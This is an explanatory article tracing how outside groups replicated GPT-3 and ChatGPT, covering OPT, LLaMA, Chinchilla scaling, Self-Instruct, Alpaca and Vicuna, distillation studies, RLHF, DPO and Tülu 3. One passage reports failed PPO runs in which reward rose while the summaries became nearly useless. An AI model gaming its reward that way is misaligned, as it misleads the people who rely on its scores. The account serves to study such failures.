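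Software had improved too. OpenAI had kept its training code private, but in April 2021 Nvidia's researchers published a paper on how to divide a very large model among thousands of chips. They released the method in a free package called Megatron-LM, which Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience later used. Black found the package frustrating to extend but "really fast". Cottier counted 11 people on Meta's core team and 25 on OpenAI's.

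The sevenfold saving is uncertain, mostly because OpenAI did not publish how many chips it used or how efficiently they ran. Cottier's 90% interval for GPT-3's cost is $5 million to $33 million, so the saving could be between threefold and nineteenfold.

### Did Meta succeed?

Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-175B on 16 standard language tasks, using the prompts from the GPT-3 paper, and it roughly matched GPT-3 on 10. Both families of models gave erratic results on three others, probably because the test sets are small. The team left two tasks out of its averages because one model seemed to have a systematic advantage on each. On one of these, the team could not reproduce GPT-3's published score even when it tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's API. Some of the gaps between the two models therefore come from differences in how each company ran the tests.

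The models differ more outside these tasks. OPT-175B produced more toxic text than GPT-3 and, on a test that compares stereotyped sentences with reversed ones, gave the stereotype a higher probability slightly more often (69.5% against 67.2%). It was also much better at recognizing hate speech. Zhang and colleagues attributed this largely to the Reddit threads in its training data. A group that trains on different text can match the original's average score and still produce a model that behaves differently.

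Its design also differs from GPT-3's. To improve stability, Meta's engineers replaced GELU, the function that GPT-3 applies inside each layer, with a simpler one called ReLU. This small change probably did little harm, but Cottier's definition of a replication requires an identical architecture.

After Cottier published his study, readers told him that people who worked with OPT-175B often found it much worse than GPT-3, and some preferred the far smaller GPT-NeoX-20B. One explanation is that developers can tune a model toward benchmarks without making it more useful. Another is that these users were comparing OPT-175B with later versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and offered through its API by late 2022. Zhang and colleagues say that OPT-175B handles direct instructions badly and tends to repeat itself, so some of the complaints probably reflected its lack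 of instruction training. But that can't explain a preference for GPT-NeoX-20B, which had no instruction training either. These reports, along with evidence he had missed while his draft sat unfinished for months, led Cottier to doubt his own verdict on OPT-175B.

Independent tests could have settled more of this, but Meta released the full OPT model only to researchers whose applications it approved. Zeng and colleagues waited months without an answer and had to copy OPT's scores from Meta's paper. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, OPT's reported score was about 1.5 points below GPT-3's. BLOOM, which they could download and test themselves, scored about 8 points below GPT-3. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, BLOOM trailed GPT-3 by about 12 points.

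Meta repeated the method at full size, and its model came close to GPT-3 on the usual benchmarks but was probably somewhat worse in use. The 23-month lag is therefore a good estimate of the time to the first serious copy, but too short for a full match.

### The first better model that anyone could download

In mid-November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could yet freely download a model that was clearly better than GPT-3. GLM-130B came close, but in October 2022 people still had to apply for its weights. It beat GPT-3 by 0.9 points on MMLU and by about 4 on LAMBADA. On 24 tasks from the BIG-bench benchmark, it scored 13.3 to GPT-3's 4.4 when the prompt contained no solved examples, but with three examples its lead shrank to 15.1 against 13.2. Part of its advantage came from differences in method. About 5% of its training tokens were tasks with instructions, and it could read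 the text on both sides of a gap, while GPT-3 reads only from left to right.

Meta published LLaMA on 24 February 2023, 33 months after the GPT-3 paper. In Meta's tests, the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. The largest version, with 65 billion parameters, scored 63% on MMLU compared with GPT-3's 44%, a much clearer advantage than GLM-130B's. Meta gave the weights only to approved researchers, as it had with OPT-175B, but within about a week somebody had posted a copy online. This leak, in early March 2023, made LLaMA the first model clearly better than GPT-3 that anyone could download.

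### How 13 billion parameters matched 175 billion

DeepMind had published the explanation in March 2022 with its Chinchilla model. Its researchers trained hundreds of models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula for the loss:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The middle term shrinks as the model gets more parameters, and the last one shrinks as it sees more tokens. For GPT-3 the formula gives

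1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 ≈ 2.00

Most of the avoidable loss is in the last term, which means OpenAI trained a very large model on too little text. Under C = 6ND, 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens add the same amount of computing. For GPT-3, 1% more tokens would have lowered the loss by about 0.0007, and 1% more parameters by only 0.0002. For a fixed amount of computing, the loss is lowest when these two gains are equal.

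Cottier used the formula to find the cheapest model with the same predicted loss as GPT-3. It has about 15 billion parameters and trains on about 1.2 trillion tokens:

1.69 + 0.141 + 0.171 ≈ 2.00

The gains are now equal, at about 0.0005 each, and the compute falls to 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of GPT-3's. Cottier put the cost of such a run in 2022 at roughly $290,000 for a group with its own chips and $960,000 for one that rented them. EleutherAI had used nearly 90% of that much compute to train GPT-NeoX-20B, finishing two months before DeepMind published. With a smaller model and much more text, EleutherAI might have come close to its founding goal.

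LLaMA was a good test of the calculation, since Meta trained its 13-billion-parameter version on one trillion tokens.

| | GPT-3 | Cheapest equivalent by the formula | LLaMA, 13-billion version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 175 billion | 15 billion | 13 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.2 trillion | 1 trillion |
| FLOP (6ND) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.05 × 10²³ | 7.8 × 10²² |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.02 |

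The formula predicts a slightly higher loss for LLaMA than for GPT-3, so LLaMA did a little better than predicted. The formula comes from DeepMind's own models and text, so it doesn't account for cleaner data or improved model designs. Two models with the same loss can also perform differently on particular tasks. Still, the prediction was about right, even though it cut the parameters by a factor of nearly 12.

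By 2026 a run of this size was small. *UberWeb* (2026) lists an 8-billion-parameter model that DatologyAI, which specializes in selecting training data, trained on one trillion tokens using 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, about 15% of GPT-3's total. By DeepMind's 2022 formula, such a model would have a loss of 2.04, slightly worse than GPT-3's, but better data has probably more than made up the difference. If an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2 to $3 an hour and runs at 40% of full speed, the final run costs between $70,000 and $100,000. On the same assumptions, the 15-billion-parameter model from Cottier's calculation would cost between $150,000 and $220,000, compared with the $12 million he estimated for OpenAI's original run.

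## Copying ChatGPT by training on its outputs

LLaMA gave outside groups a good base model, but they still had to teach it to follow instructions, a job OpenAI had paid contractors to do. In the spring of 2023, several university teams avoided that expense by training LLaMA on text that OpenAI's models had written.

### How a model writes training data

The method comes from Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, published the month after ChatGPT's launch. They wanted instruction data without hiring writers, so they had GPT-3 produce the data and then fine-tuned GPT-3 on it:

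1. The researchers and their labmates write 175 seed tasks by hand, each with an instruction and one worked example.
2. A program picks eight instructions from the pool, prints them as a numbered list and has GPT-3 continue the list from number nine. Six of the eight come from people and two from earlier rounds, which keeps the new tasks varied.
3. GPT-3 writes examples for each new instruction: an input if the task needs one, and then the answer. For classification tasks it tended to invent inputs that all had the same label (for grammar checking, it usually wrote correct sentences). For those tasks the program asks for the possible labels first, and then for an input to match each one.
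4. The program discards near-copies. It keeps an instruction only if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1, is below 0.7 against every instruction already in the pool. It also removes tasks about images and graphs, and examples that pair the same input with different answers.
5. The surviving tasks join the pool and the loop repeats. At the end, the team fine-tunes the model on everything the loop produced.

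The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, for about $600 in API fees. Fine-tuning through OpenAI's paid service cost another $338. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92% had a valid instruction but only 58% had an acceptable answer.

Training on the sloppy examples still raised GPT-3's score on a benchmark of 119 language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. An early InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on human-written responses, scored 40.8. GPT-3 started so low partly because it rambled and kept writing after it had answered, so even sloppy examples could teach it what an answer looks like. When people rated responses to 252 more practical instructions, the gains nearly flattened after about 16,000 training instructions.

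Wang and colleagues also had the newest InstructGPT model rewrite all the answers, and trained GPT-3 on those instead. The resulting model did 10% better in human ratings. This change turned the method into distillation from a stronger model, and other groups adopted this version.

### Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala

On 13 March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford presented a chatbot called Alpaca. They reused the 175 seed tasks and had text-davinci-003, a late InstructGPT model, write 52,000 instructions and answers for less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100. The five student authors then compared replies from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to text-davinci-003's 89.

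The standard error of a win rate from 179 comparisons is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 179) ≈ 0.037

so the tie fits a true win rate anywhere from about 43% to 58%. Alpaca also stated falsehoods more often than text-davinci-003. One example was that Dar es Salaam is the capital of Tanzania, which stopped being true in 1974.

Two and a half weeks later, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) announced a 13-billion-parameter chatbot from a team at five universities. The team trained LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Training cost around $300 on spare cloud machines that the provider could take back at any time.

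Vicuna became known for reaching "90%" of ChatGPT's quality. The figure comes from GPT-4, which graded each chatbot's answers to 80 questions on a 10-point scale. Vicuna scored 638 in total and ChatGPT 693, a ratio of 92%. This overstates how close they were, because even plain LLaMA, with no instruction training, scored 513 in a separate comparison, or 74% of ChatGPT's total. The grades also depended on the opponent, since Vicuna scored 694 against LLaMA but 638 against ChatGPT. LMSYS called the test "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging math and code.

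| Model | Published | Base model | Training data | Cost | Reported closeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 with Self-Instruct | December 2022 | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 82,439 examples by GPT-3 | About $940 | 5 points behind an early InstructGPT in human ratings |
| Alpaca | 13 March 2023 | LLaMA, 7 billion | 52,000 examples by text-davinci-003 | Under $600 | 90 wins to 89 against text-davinci-003 |
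| Vicuna | 30 March 2023 | LLaMA, 13 billion | About 70,000 ChatGPT conversations | About $300 | 92% of ChatGPT's points from GPT-4 |

Researchers at Berkeley released Koala, which also started from LLaMA, on about 3 April. Its download page, *Koala*, offers only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, so users need LLaMA's weights to run it.

### The wait for a base model

Alpaca appeared 103 days after ChatGPT but only 17 days after LLaMA. Vicuna followed LLaMA by 34 days and Koala by 38. Taori and colleagues wrote that a university team needed a strong pretrained model and good instruction data. Self-Instruct had provided a way to get the data in December 2022, and Meta released LLaMA in February 2023. Most of the delay between ChatGPT and its first cheap imitation was therefore spent waiting for a suitable pretrained model.

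The computing time also shows how much these projects relied on LLaMA. LMSYS lists 135,000 GPU-hours for pretraining the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. Fine-tuning it into Vicuna took eight GPUs one day, or 192 GPU-hours, about 1/700 as much.

A better base model was probably only part of the explanation. Self-Instruct was only about two months old when LLaMA came out, so few groups had had time to try it. LLaMA's size also mattered, because it was small enough for hobbyists to use. Anyone could already download BLOOM, but it was so large that fine-tuning it was far more expensive. Software developer Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* lists what hobbyists did with LLaMA in the three days up to Alpaca's release. One ran the 7-billion-parameter version on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny and very cheap computer, at ten seconds per token.

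### Testing the imitations

By May 2023, many people in the tech industry believed that companies like OpenAI would soon have no advantage. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested that belief. Its eight authors included all seven of Koala's, so the criticism came from people who had trained a chatbot on ChatGPT's outputs.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA on between 300,000 and 150 million tokens of imitation data. The main dataset was broad, combining about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. A narrower dataset contained 6,000 short questions and answers written by ChatGPT, similar to those in Natural Questions, a benchmark of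 factual questions about Wikipedia topics.

About 70 crowd workers compared replies from ChatGPT and the imitation models on 255 prompts, without seeing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Ratings barely changed as the researchers added imitation data, but rose steadily as they used bigger base models. GPT-4, used as a judge, favored ChatGPT slightly more than the crowd workers did but showed the same trends. The prompts included no coding tasks, because crowd workers can't reliably check code.

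The models looked much worse on benchmarks. On MMLU's exam questions, HumanEval's programming tasks and Natural Questions, models trained on the broad mix did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA answered 20% of Natural Questions correctly before fine-tuning and 15% after training on the broad mix, while ChatGPT answered 31%. Training LLaMA instead on the narrow dataset of 6,000 targeted examples raised its score to 27%, which closed 7 of the 11 points between the base model and ChatGPT.

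### Why style was easier to copy

Gudibande and colleagues also measured how closely the imitations resembled ChatGPT in form. For a rough upper limit, they had ChatGPT answer the same prompts twice and compared the two sets of answers.

| Measure | LLaMA | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
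| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation of reply length with ChatGPT's | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

By these measures, the best imitation was almost as similar to ChatGPT as ChatGPT was to itself. Raters without expertise or much time had little besides these similarities to judge by. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was completely wrong.

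Style is easier to learn than facts because every reply in the dataset displays it, while most facts appear in no replies and the rest in only a few. LLaMA got its facts from a trillion tokens of pretraining text, about 6,700 times more than even the largest imitation dataset contained. The researchers describe fine-tuning as a way to get a model to use what it learned in pretraining.

Imitation can also make a weak model less truthful. Suppose ChatGPT correctly gives a minor poet's birthplace, which LLaMA did not learn in pretraining. Training LLaMA on that reply teaches it to name a birthplace confidently when it has no basis for one, and it may then do the same for other poets.

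Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open groups should work on better base models. They thought that a group whose base model was as good as a rival's could easily copy the rival's style without paying people to write examples. Their experiment supports the advice about base models fairly well, but it covers only SFT on simply collected data. They mention but did not try other ways to use a stronger model, such as having it supply the feedback for RLHF.

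The early success of imitation may have slowed work on the rest of ChatGPT's training method. Lambert recalls that after Alpaca many companies doubted they needed RLHF, and that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" became a common phrase.

### Training on explanations

The best-known reply was Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model built on LLaMA that Microsoft researchers introduced in June 2023. They argued that earlier imitations had been trained on short answers, which gave the models little to copy besides the answer itself. They trained Orca on detailed explanations that ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote when told, for example, to think step by step.

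Newer experiments support part of this argument. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on math problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the model scored 0.8% before training and 3.4% after training on questions and final answers alone. It scored between 52% and 55% when the training data also included step-by-step working from a commercial model (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview).

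The jump probably overstates how much math the student learned. A recent model of this size that solves fewer than 1% of grade-school problems is more likely failing to write out its steps and give the answer in the expected form than unable to do the arithmetic. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, training on final answers raised the student's score from 1% to 11%, and adding worked solutions raised it only to between 12% and 16%, which is consistent with this explanation.

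The datasets have also grown. Gudibande and colleagues expected that broadly matching ChatGPT would take an imitation dataset close to the size of a pretraining dataset. By Lambert's estimates, Alpaca's data came to about 10 million tokens, the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 used about 500 million in 2024, and OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset of long reasoning traces, has about 10 billion. That is a thousand times as much as Alpaca's but still a hundredth of LLaMA's pretraining data. Lambert also thinks strong models now write better training responses than most people can supply at scale, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems.

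### How much ability outputs carry

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, used an artificial task to separate facts from skills. Each "fact" was a table that assigned a random digit to every pair of digits, so a model could only memorize it. The skill was combining several lookups in the right order, for example by working out two branches separately and then joining the results. They trained teacher models to have extra facts, extra skill or both, and tried to pass these on to student models.

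In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempt, and training compares its probabilities for each token with the teacher's. The skill transferred well. Students got 79% right on arrangements that had appeared in neither the teacher's training nor their own, while students whose teacher lacked the skill got less than 1%. Facts mostly did not transfer. Students got 13% of single lookups right, and less than 1% of chains in which every step needed a new fact.

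The cause was the formula that training minimizes. If the teacher gives a token probability q and the student gives it p, training can minimize one of two sums over all possible next tokens:

forward: Σ q log(q / p)

reverse: Σ p log(p / q)

Tang and Yang had used the reverse form, which is common in practice. It multiplies each token's correction by the probability the student already gives that token, so a correct digit with a probability near zero gets almost no correction. This is probably one reason switching to the forward form restored much of the transfer of facts. SFT on a teacher's text approximates the forward form, which fits the finding that 6,000 targeted questions taught LLaMA some facts. People who copied ChatGPT could use only its text, since OpenAI did not show them its probabilities.

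Training on another model's text can also harm a student model, which may help explain why the broad mix made LLaMA worse at Natural Questions. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B separately on replies rewritten by GPT-4.1 and on replies it had rewritten itself. The model kept more of its score on GPQA's science questions after training on its own rewrites. Rewrites by Anthropic's Sonnet 5 also lowered the score, but those by a larger Qwen model did not. Text that resembles the student's own writing seems to do less harm, however strong the model that wrote it.

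A model can pass on an ability through unrelated text if the student shares its base model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to count letters with 95.2% accuracy. They then had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions and filtered out anything about letters or spelling. Training a fresh copy on the remaining answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. Alpaca and Vicuna probably did not benefit from this effect, because earlier work found that a similar hidden transfer failed between models with different bases, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

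What student models learn from openly relevant text is still mostly narrow. The students in *Imprinting* (2026) improved on MMLU-Pro, the exam benchmark closest to their training questions, but most of their scores on graduate-level science and instruction following barely changed. They also picked up their teacher's caution or permissiveness toward harmful requests. Similarly, imitation models in 2023 became less toxic as they learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT did.

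A student model can also learn from a teacher that provides only text without copying its replies. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student queries a stronger model while practicing long tasks, and training then uses the advice to score the student's own attempts. The full method scored 59.8, compared with 47.5 without the distillation step. A version that imitated the stronger model's responses scored 55.4, achieving about two-thirds of the gain.

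## Rebuilding ChatGPT's training from human feedback

Alpaca and Vicuna left out the part of OpenAI's method that uses people's judgments of a model's replies. Outside groups took much longer to rebuild that part. It needs little computing, but the human data and the training software were much harder to get. Training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 2% of GPT-3's pretraining total. Its supervised fine-tuning took about a twelfth as much computing as the reinforcement learning.

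### The three steps of InstructGPT

OpenAI began with demonstrations, about 13,000 prompts and responses used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote some of the prompts, and others came from customers who had tried early versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. Rivals without a product had no customer prompts, and public datasets were a poor substitute. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's replies to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. The collections favor tasks with easily checked answers, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted help with writing and brainstorming.

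The next step was the reward model, which learned from contractors' rankings for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the shortest rankings, of four responses, give 6 pairs and the longest, of nine, give 36. The whole dataset therefore held somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. With x for the prompt, y₁ for the preferred response and y₂ for the rejected one, the reward model's loss is

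−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here σ turns the gap between the two scores into the probability that a person would pick y₁. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69, while a gap of 1 gives 73% and a loss of 0.31. People's choices are noisy, which limits how accurately any reward model can predict them. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of people whose choices weren't in their training data about 70% of the time.

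The last step, reinforcement learning with PPO, used about 31,000 customer prompts and no new human labels. Alongside the reward model, PPO uses a value model, which predicts what score a response should get. PPO makes a response more likely if it beats the prediction and less likely if it falls short, and limits how far a single update can move the probabilities. The quantity to maximize is

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

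where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the SFT model gave it at the start. The number β sets how much drifting away from the SFT model costs. Doubling a response's probability costs 0.69β, and making it 1,000 times as likely costs 6.9β.

Reinforcement learning had lowered the model's scores on reading comprehension and translation, so Ouyang and colleagues added a term that rewards it for predicting ordinary pretraining text. This reversed part of the drop. They also kept the reward model at 6 billion parameters, even for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, partly because a full-size reward model could be unstable to train.

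### Rival assistants

OpenAI had published papers on RLHF for language models in 2019 and 2020, so other labs could start on it well before InstructGPT. Researchers also took the knowledge with them when they changed labs. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, co-wrote OpenAI's 2020 paper on training models to summarize Reddit posts. Amanda Askell worked on InstructGPT and had moved to Anthropic by the time the InstructGPT paper came out.

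Anthropic published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) three months before Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT paper, which calls it concurrent work. In April 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues) described a 52-billion-parameter chatbot trained with RLHF. Crowd workers chatted with it and picked the better of two replies at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke it and picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic skipped SFT on written demonstrations and retrained the model about once a week on fresh comparisons.

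Anthropic had a working assistant more than seven months before ChatGPT. In December 2022 it published *Constitutional AI*, which replaces people's judgments of harmfulness with a model's own. The paper came out too soon after ChatGPT's launch for the research to have been a response. Anthropic had done most of the work behind Claude in parallel with OpenAI by the time it opened Claude to customers in March 2023.

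DeepMind was also early. In September 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* presented Sparrow, a chatbot trained with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Geoffrey Irving, who had co-written OpenAI's 2019 paper, worked on it. DeepMind did not release Sparrow to the public.

Google's Bard started from LaMDA, a chat model that Google had described in early 2022. According to Bai and colleagues, LaMDA's developers used supervised methods and had people rate single replies, but did not use reinforcement learning. Bard therefore came from a separate line of research. Baidu said it used SFT and RLHF in Ernie Bot, which makes it the most likely of the March 2023 products to be a reproduction of ChatGPT, but the company gave too little detail for outsiders to judge how closely it followed OpenAI.

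| Assistant | Developer | Release | Days after ChatGPT | Relation to OpenAI's method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | Anthropic | 14 March 2023 | 104 | Parallel work |
| Ernie Bot | Baidu | 16 March 2023 (to invited users) | 106 | Probably a reproduction |
| Bard | Google | 21 March 2023 | 111 | Parallel work by a different method |
| Llama 2-Chat | Meta | 18 July 2023 | 230 | Documented rebuild with changes |

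Llama 2-Chat, the best documented rebuild of the four, came more than 16 months after the InstructGPT paper. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators compared two replies at a time instead of ranking a longer list as InstructGPT's did, and Meta collected separate judgments of helpfulness and safety.

### What open groups lacked

The human data was so expensive because Meta had to keep collecting it. Each round of tuning changed the kind of text the model wrote, and a reward model can quickly become inaccurate on text unlike its training data. Meta therefore gathered new comparisons, using the latest model, before each round. In July 2023 Arena, an LMSYS site where visitors vote between two chatbots' replies, cited an outside estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on this data, more than 13,000 times what Alpaca cost. Meta did not release the data.

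Anthropic had publicly released its human preference data on helpfulness in 2022, and OpenAI had shared the preference data from its summarization work. But a group that relied on either dataset was training its reward model on outputs from another lab's model.

PPO was also hard to run. It typically keeps three or four models in memory at once: the model in training, the frozen SFT model, the reward model and often a separate value model. Training also has to pause repeatedly while the model writes new responses. Lambert notes that RLHF needs more computing, data and time than SFT, and that good practice for training reward models is still not well established.

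Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, give three reasons the open-source community struggled to reproduce OpenAI's pipeline. Small choices in the code can make training unstable, long answers to open-ended instructions are hard to grade, and experiments take a long time. A group that gets a bad model often can't tell whether the cause is a bug, poor data or a badly chosen setting.

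### Repeating OpenAI's summarization study

Huang and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by replicating OpenAI's 2020 summarization study instead. Summaries are short, so training is faster and bad summaries are easier to spot. OpenAI had also released the study's human data, reference code and a trained 1.3-billion-parameter model, which it did not do for InstructGPT. The team, led from Hugging Face, published its replication in March 2024, more than three years after the original.

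The team used Pythia, EleutherAI's family of open base models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. SFT used 116,722 summaries written by people, and the reward model used 92,858 comparisons. PPO then ran for a million practice summaries. The team used one learning rate for all three stages, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good value for each. They repeated the training with four random seeds, which change the random choices made during training.

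They list 25 details of the data, code and settings. Several were missing from OpenAI's paper, and one was wrong there:

- The paper gives a formula for the reward model's random starting weights that disagrees with OpenAI's code. The replication follows the code.
- OpenAI trained for a million practice summaries but had only 116,722 posts in that dataset. Huang and colleagues guessed that it had cycled through the posts repeatedly, and did the same.
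- Many programmers use one symbol both to end a text and to fill empty space after it. Training software ignores the filler, so the model never learns to stop.
- The reward model's score means something only at the symbol that ends a summary. The team suspects that OpenAI gave any summary without that symbol a fixed score of −1, which also pushes the model to be brief.

Any of these could spoil a run without causing an error message. A group working only from a paper would have to find them by trial and error.

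The replication reproduced OpenAI's main result that bigger models do better at every stage. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models beat OpenAI's released model, and GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the best large model's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The PPO models wrote longer summaries and the judge tended to favor length, which may have inflated that figure, but they still beat the SFT models when the team compared summaries of similar length.

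Training failed in two runs with the smallest model. The penalty did not keep the model close to its SFT version, and total reward rose while the summaries became nearly useless. Some were whole sentences with the spaces removed, and GPT-3.5 preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The 1-billion-parameter reward models were probably too weak to train against, since they agreed with GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40% of the time, compared with 77% for the largest. A group that had tried only the smallest size might have concluded that the method didn't work.

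This is a good, explicit replication, but of a much easier task than ChatGPT's. It also used OpenAI's human comparisons, the most expensive part. It doesn't show how long an open group would have needed to collect equivalent data and repeat InstructGPT at full size.

### A simpler substitute

Many open groups had already found a way around PPO. In May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a model can learn from comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the same objective as InstructGPT's last step. The ideal model for that objective has a known form:

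π*(y|x) = π_SFT(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) would be very expensive to calculate, because it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Write s(y) for β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ). Putting s in place of r in the reward model's loss leaves

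−log σ( s(y₁) − s(y₂) )

Training on this loss adjusts the language model directly, with s serving as an implicit reward. The model starts out identical to its SFT version, so s is 0 for both responses and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order produce larger corrections.

A group that already has comparisons can run DPO much like SFT, with two models in memory and no new responses to generate. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and it matched or outperformed PPO at summarization, single-turn dialogue and controlling sentiment. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), skipping the reward model and reinforcement learning makes DPO much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

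However, Huang and colleagues found that DPO's implicit reward predicted people's choices less accurately than reward models trained on the same comparisons, at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. They suggest this is partly because a reward model can change its score by adjusting a single output, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens. With their setting of β = 0.05, raising the implicit reward s by 0.5 means making a response about 22,000 times as likely, or each token about 1.4 times as likely in a 30-token response. The basic version of DPO also learns from a fixed set of responses, so it gets no human judgments of the text the model writes later in training.

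Open developers adopted DPO quickly. By December 2023, three well-known open-weight chat models had been trained with it: Hugging Face's Zephyr 7B, the Allen Institute's Tulu 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B from the French company Mistral. *Camels in a changing climate* (Ivison 2023) presented Tulu 2 as "an open-source ChatGPT equivalent". Within seven months of the DPO paper, these groups had a working substitute for RLHF, but they had not reproduced OpenAI's method.

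### Tülu 3's documented recipe

Good documentation took another year. In November 2024, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) released *Tülu 3*, a set of models built on Meta's Llama 3.1, together with the data, code, intermediate models and test software. At that point, no developer had published the post-training data (the data used after pretraining) for any of the 50 highest-ranked models on LMSYS's voting site.

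The Tülu 3 recipe begins with SFT on about 939,000 prompts, 70 times as many as InstructGPT used. Next comes DPO on about 354,000 comparisons, some of which pair the SFT model's responses with those of other models. The last stage is RLVR on math problems and on instructions a program can check, such as writing a required number of paragraphs. The developers chose DPO over PPO because it made experiments simpler and cheaper.

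| Average over 12 benchmarks | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After SFT | 60.6 | 72.6 |
| After DPO | 64.7 | 76.2 |
| After RLVR | 65.1 | 76.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, for comparison | 64.7 | 64.7 |

Most of the gain after SFT came from DPO, with the largest improvement in chat. On AlpacaEval 2, where a strong model compares replies, the 70-billion-parameter version's score rose from 26% to 50%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average is less reliable, partly because the team had to estimate one of its scores. The developers also tuned their recipe on these benchmarks, which favors their own models.

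Tülu 3 is a documented way to build a ChatGPT-like model, but it differs from OpenAI's recipe at almost every step. The team used synthetic comparisons instead of contractors' rankings, and it relied partly on distillation, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote much of the new math and coding data. The team was stricter than Vicuna's developers about data sources, leaving out the ShareGPT conversations because the people who posted them had not agreed to their use in training.

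### When an open model matched GPT-3.5

Human votes put the match in December 2023. LMSYS's voting site shows visitors two anonymous replies to their own prompt, and they pick the better one. LMSYS turns the votes into ratings, where a model rated A should beat a model rated B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

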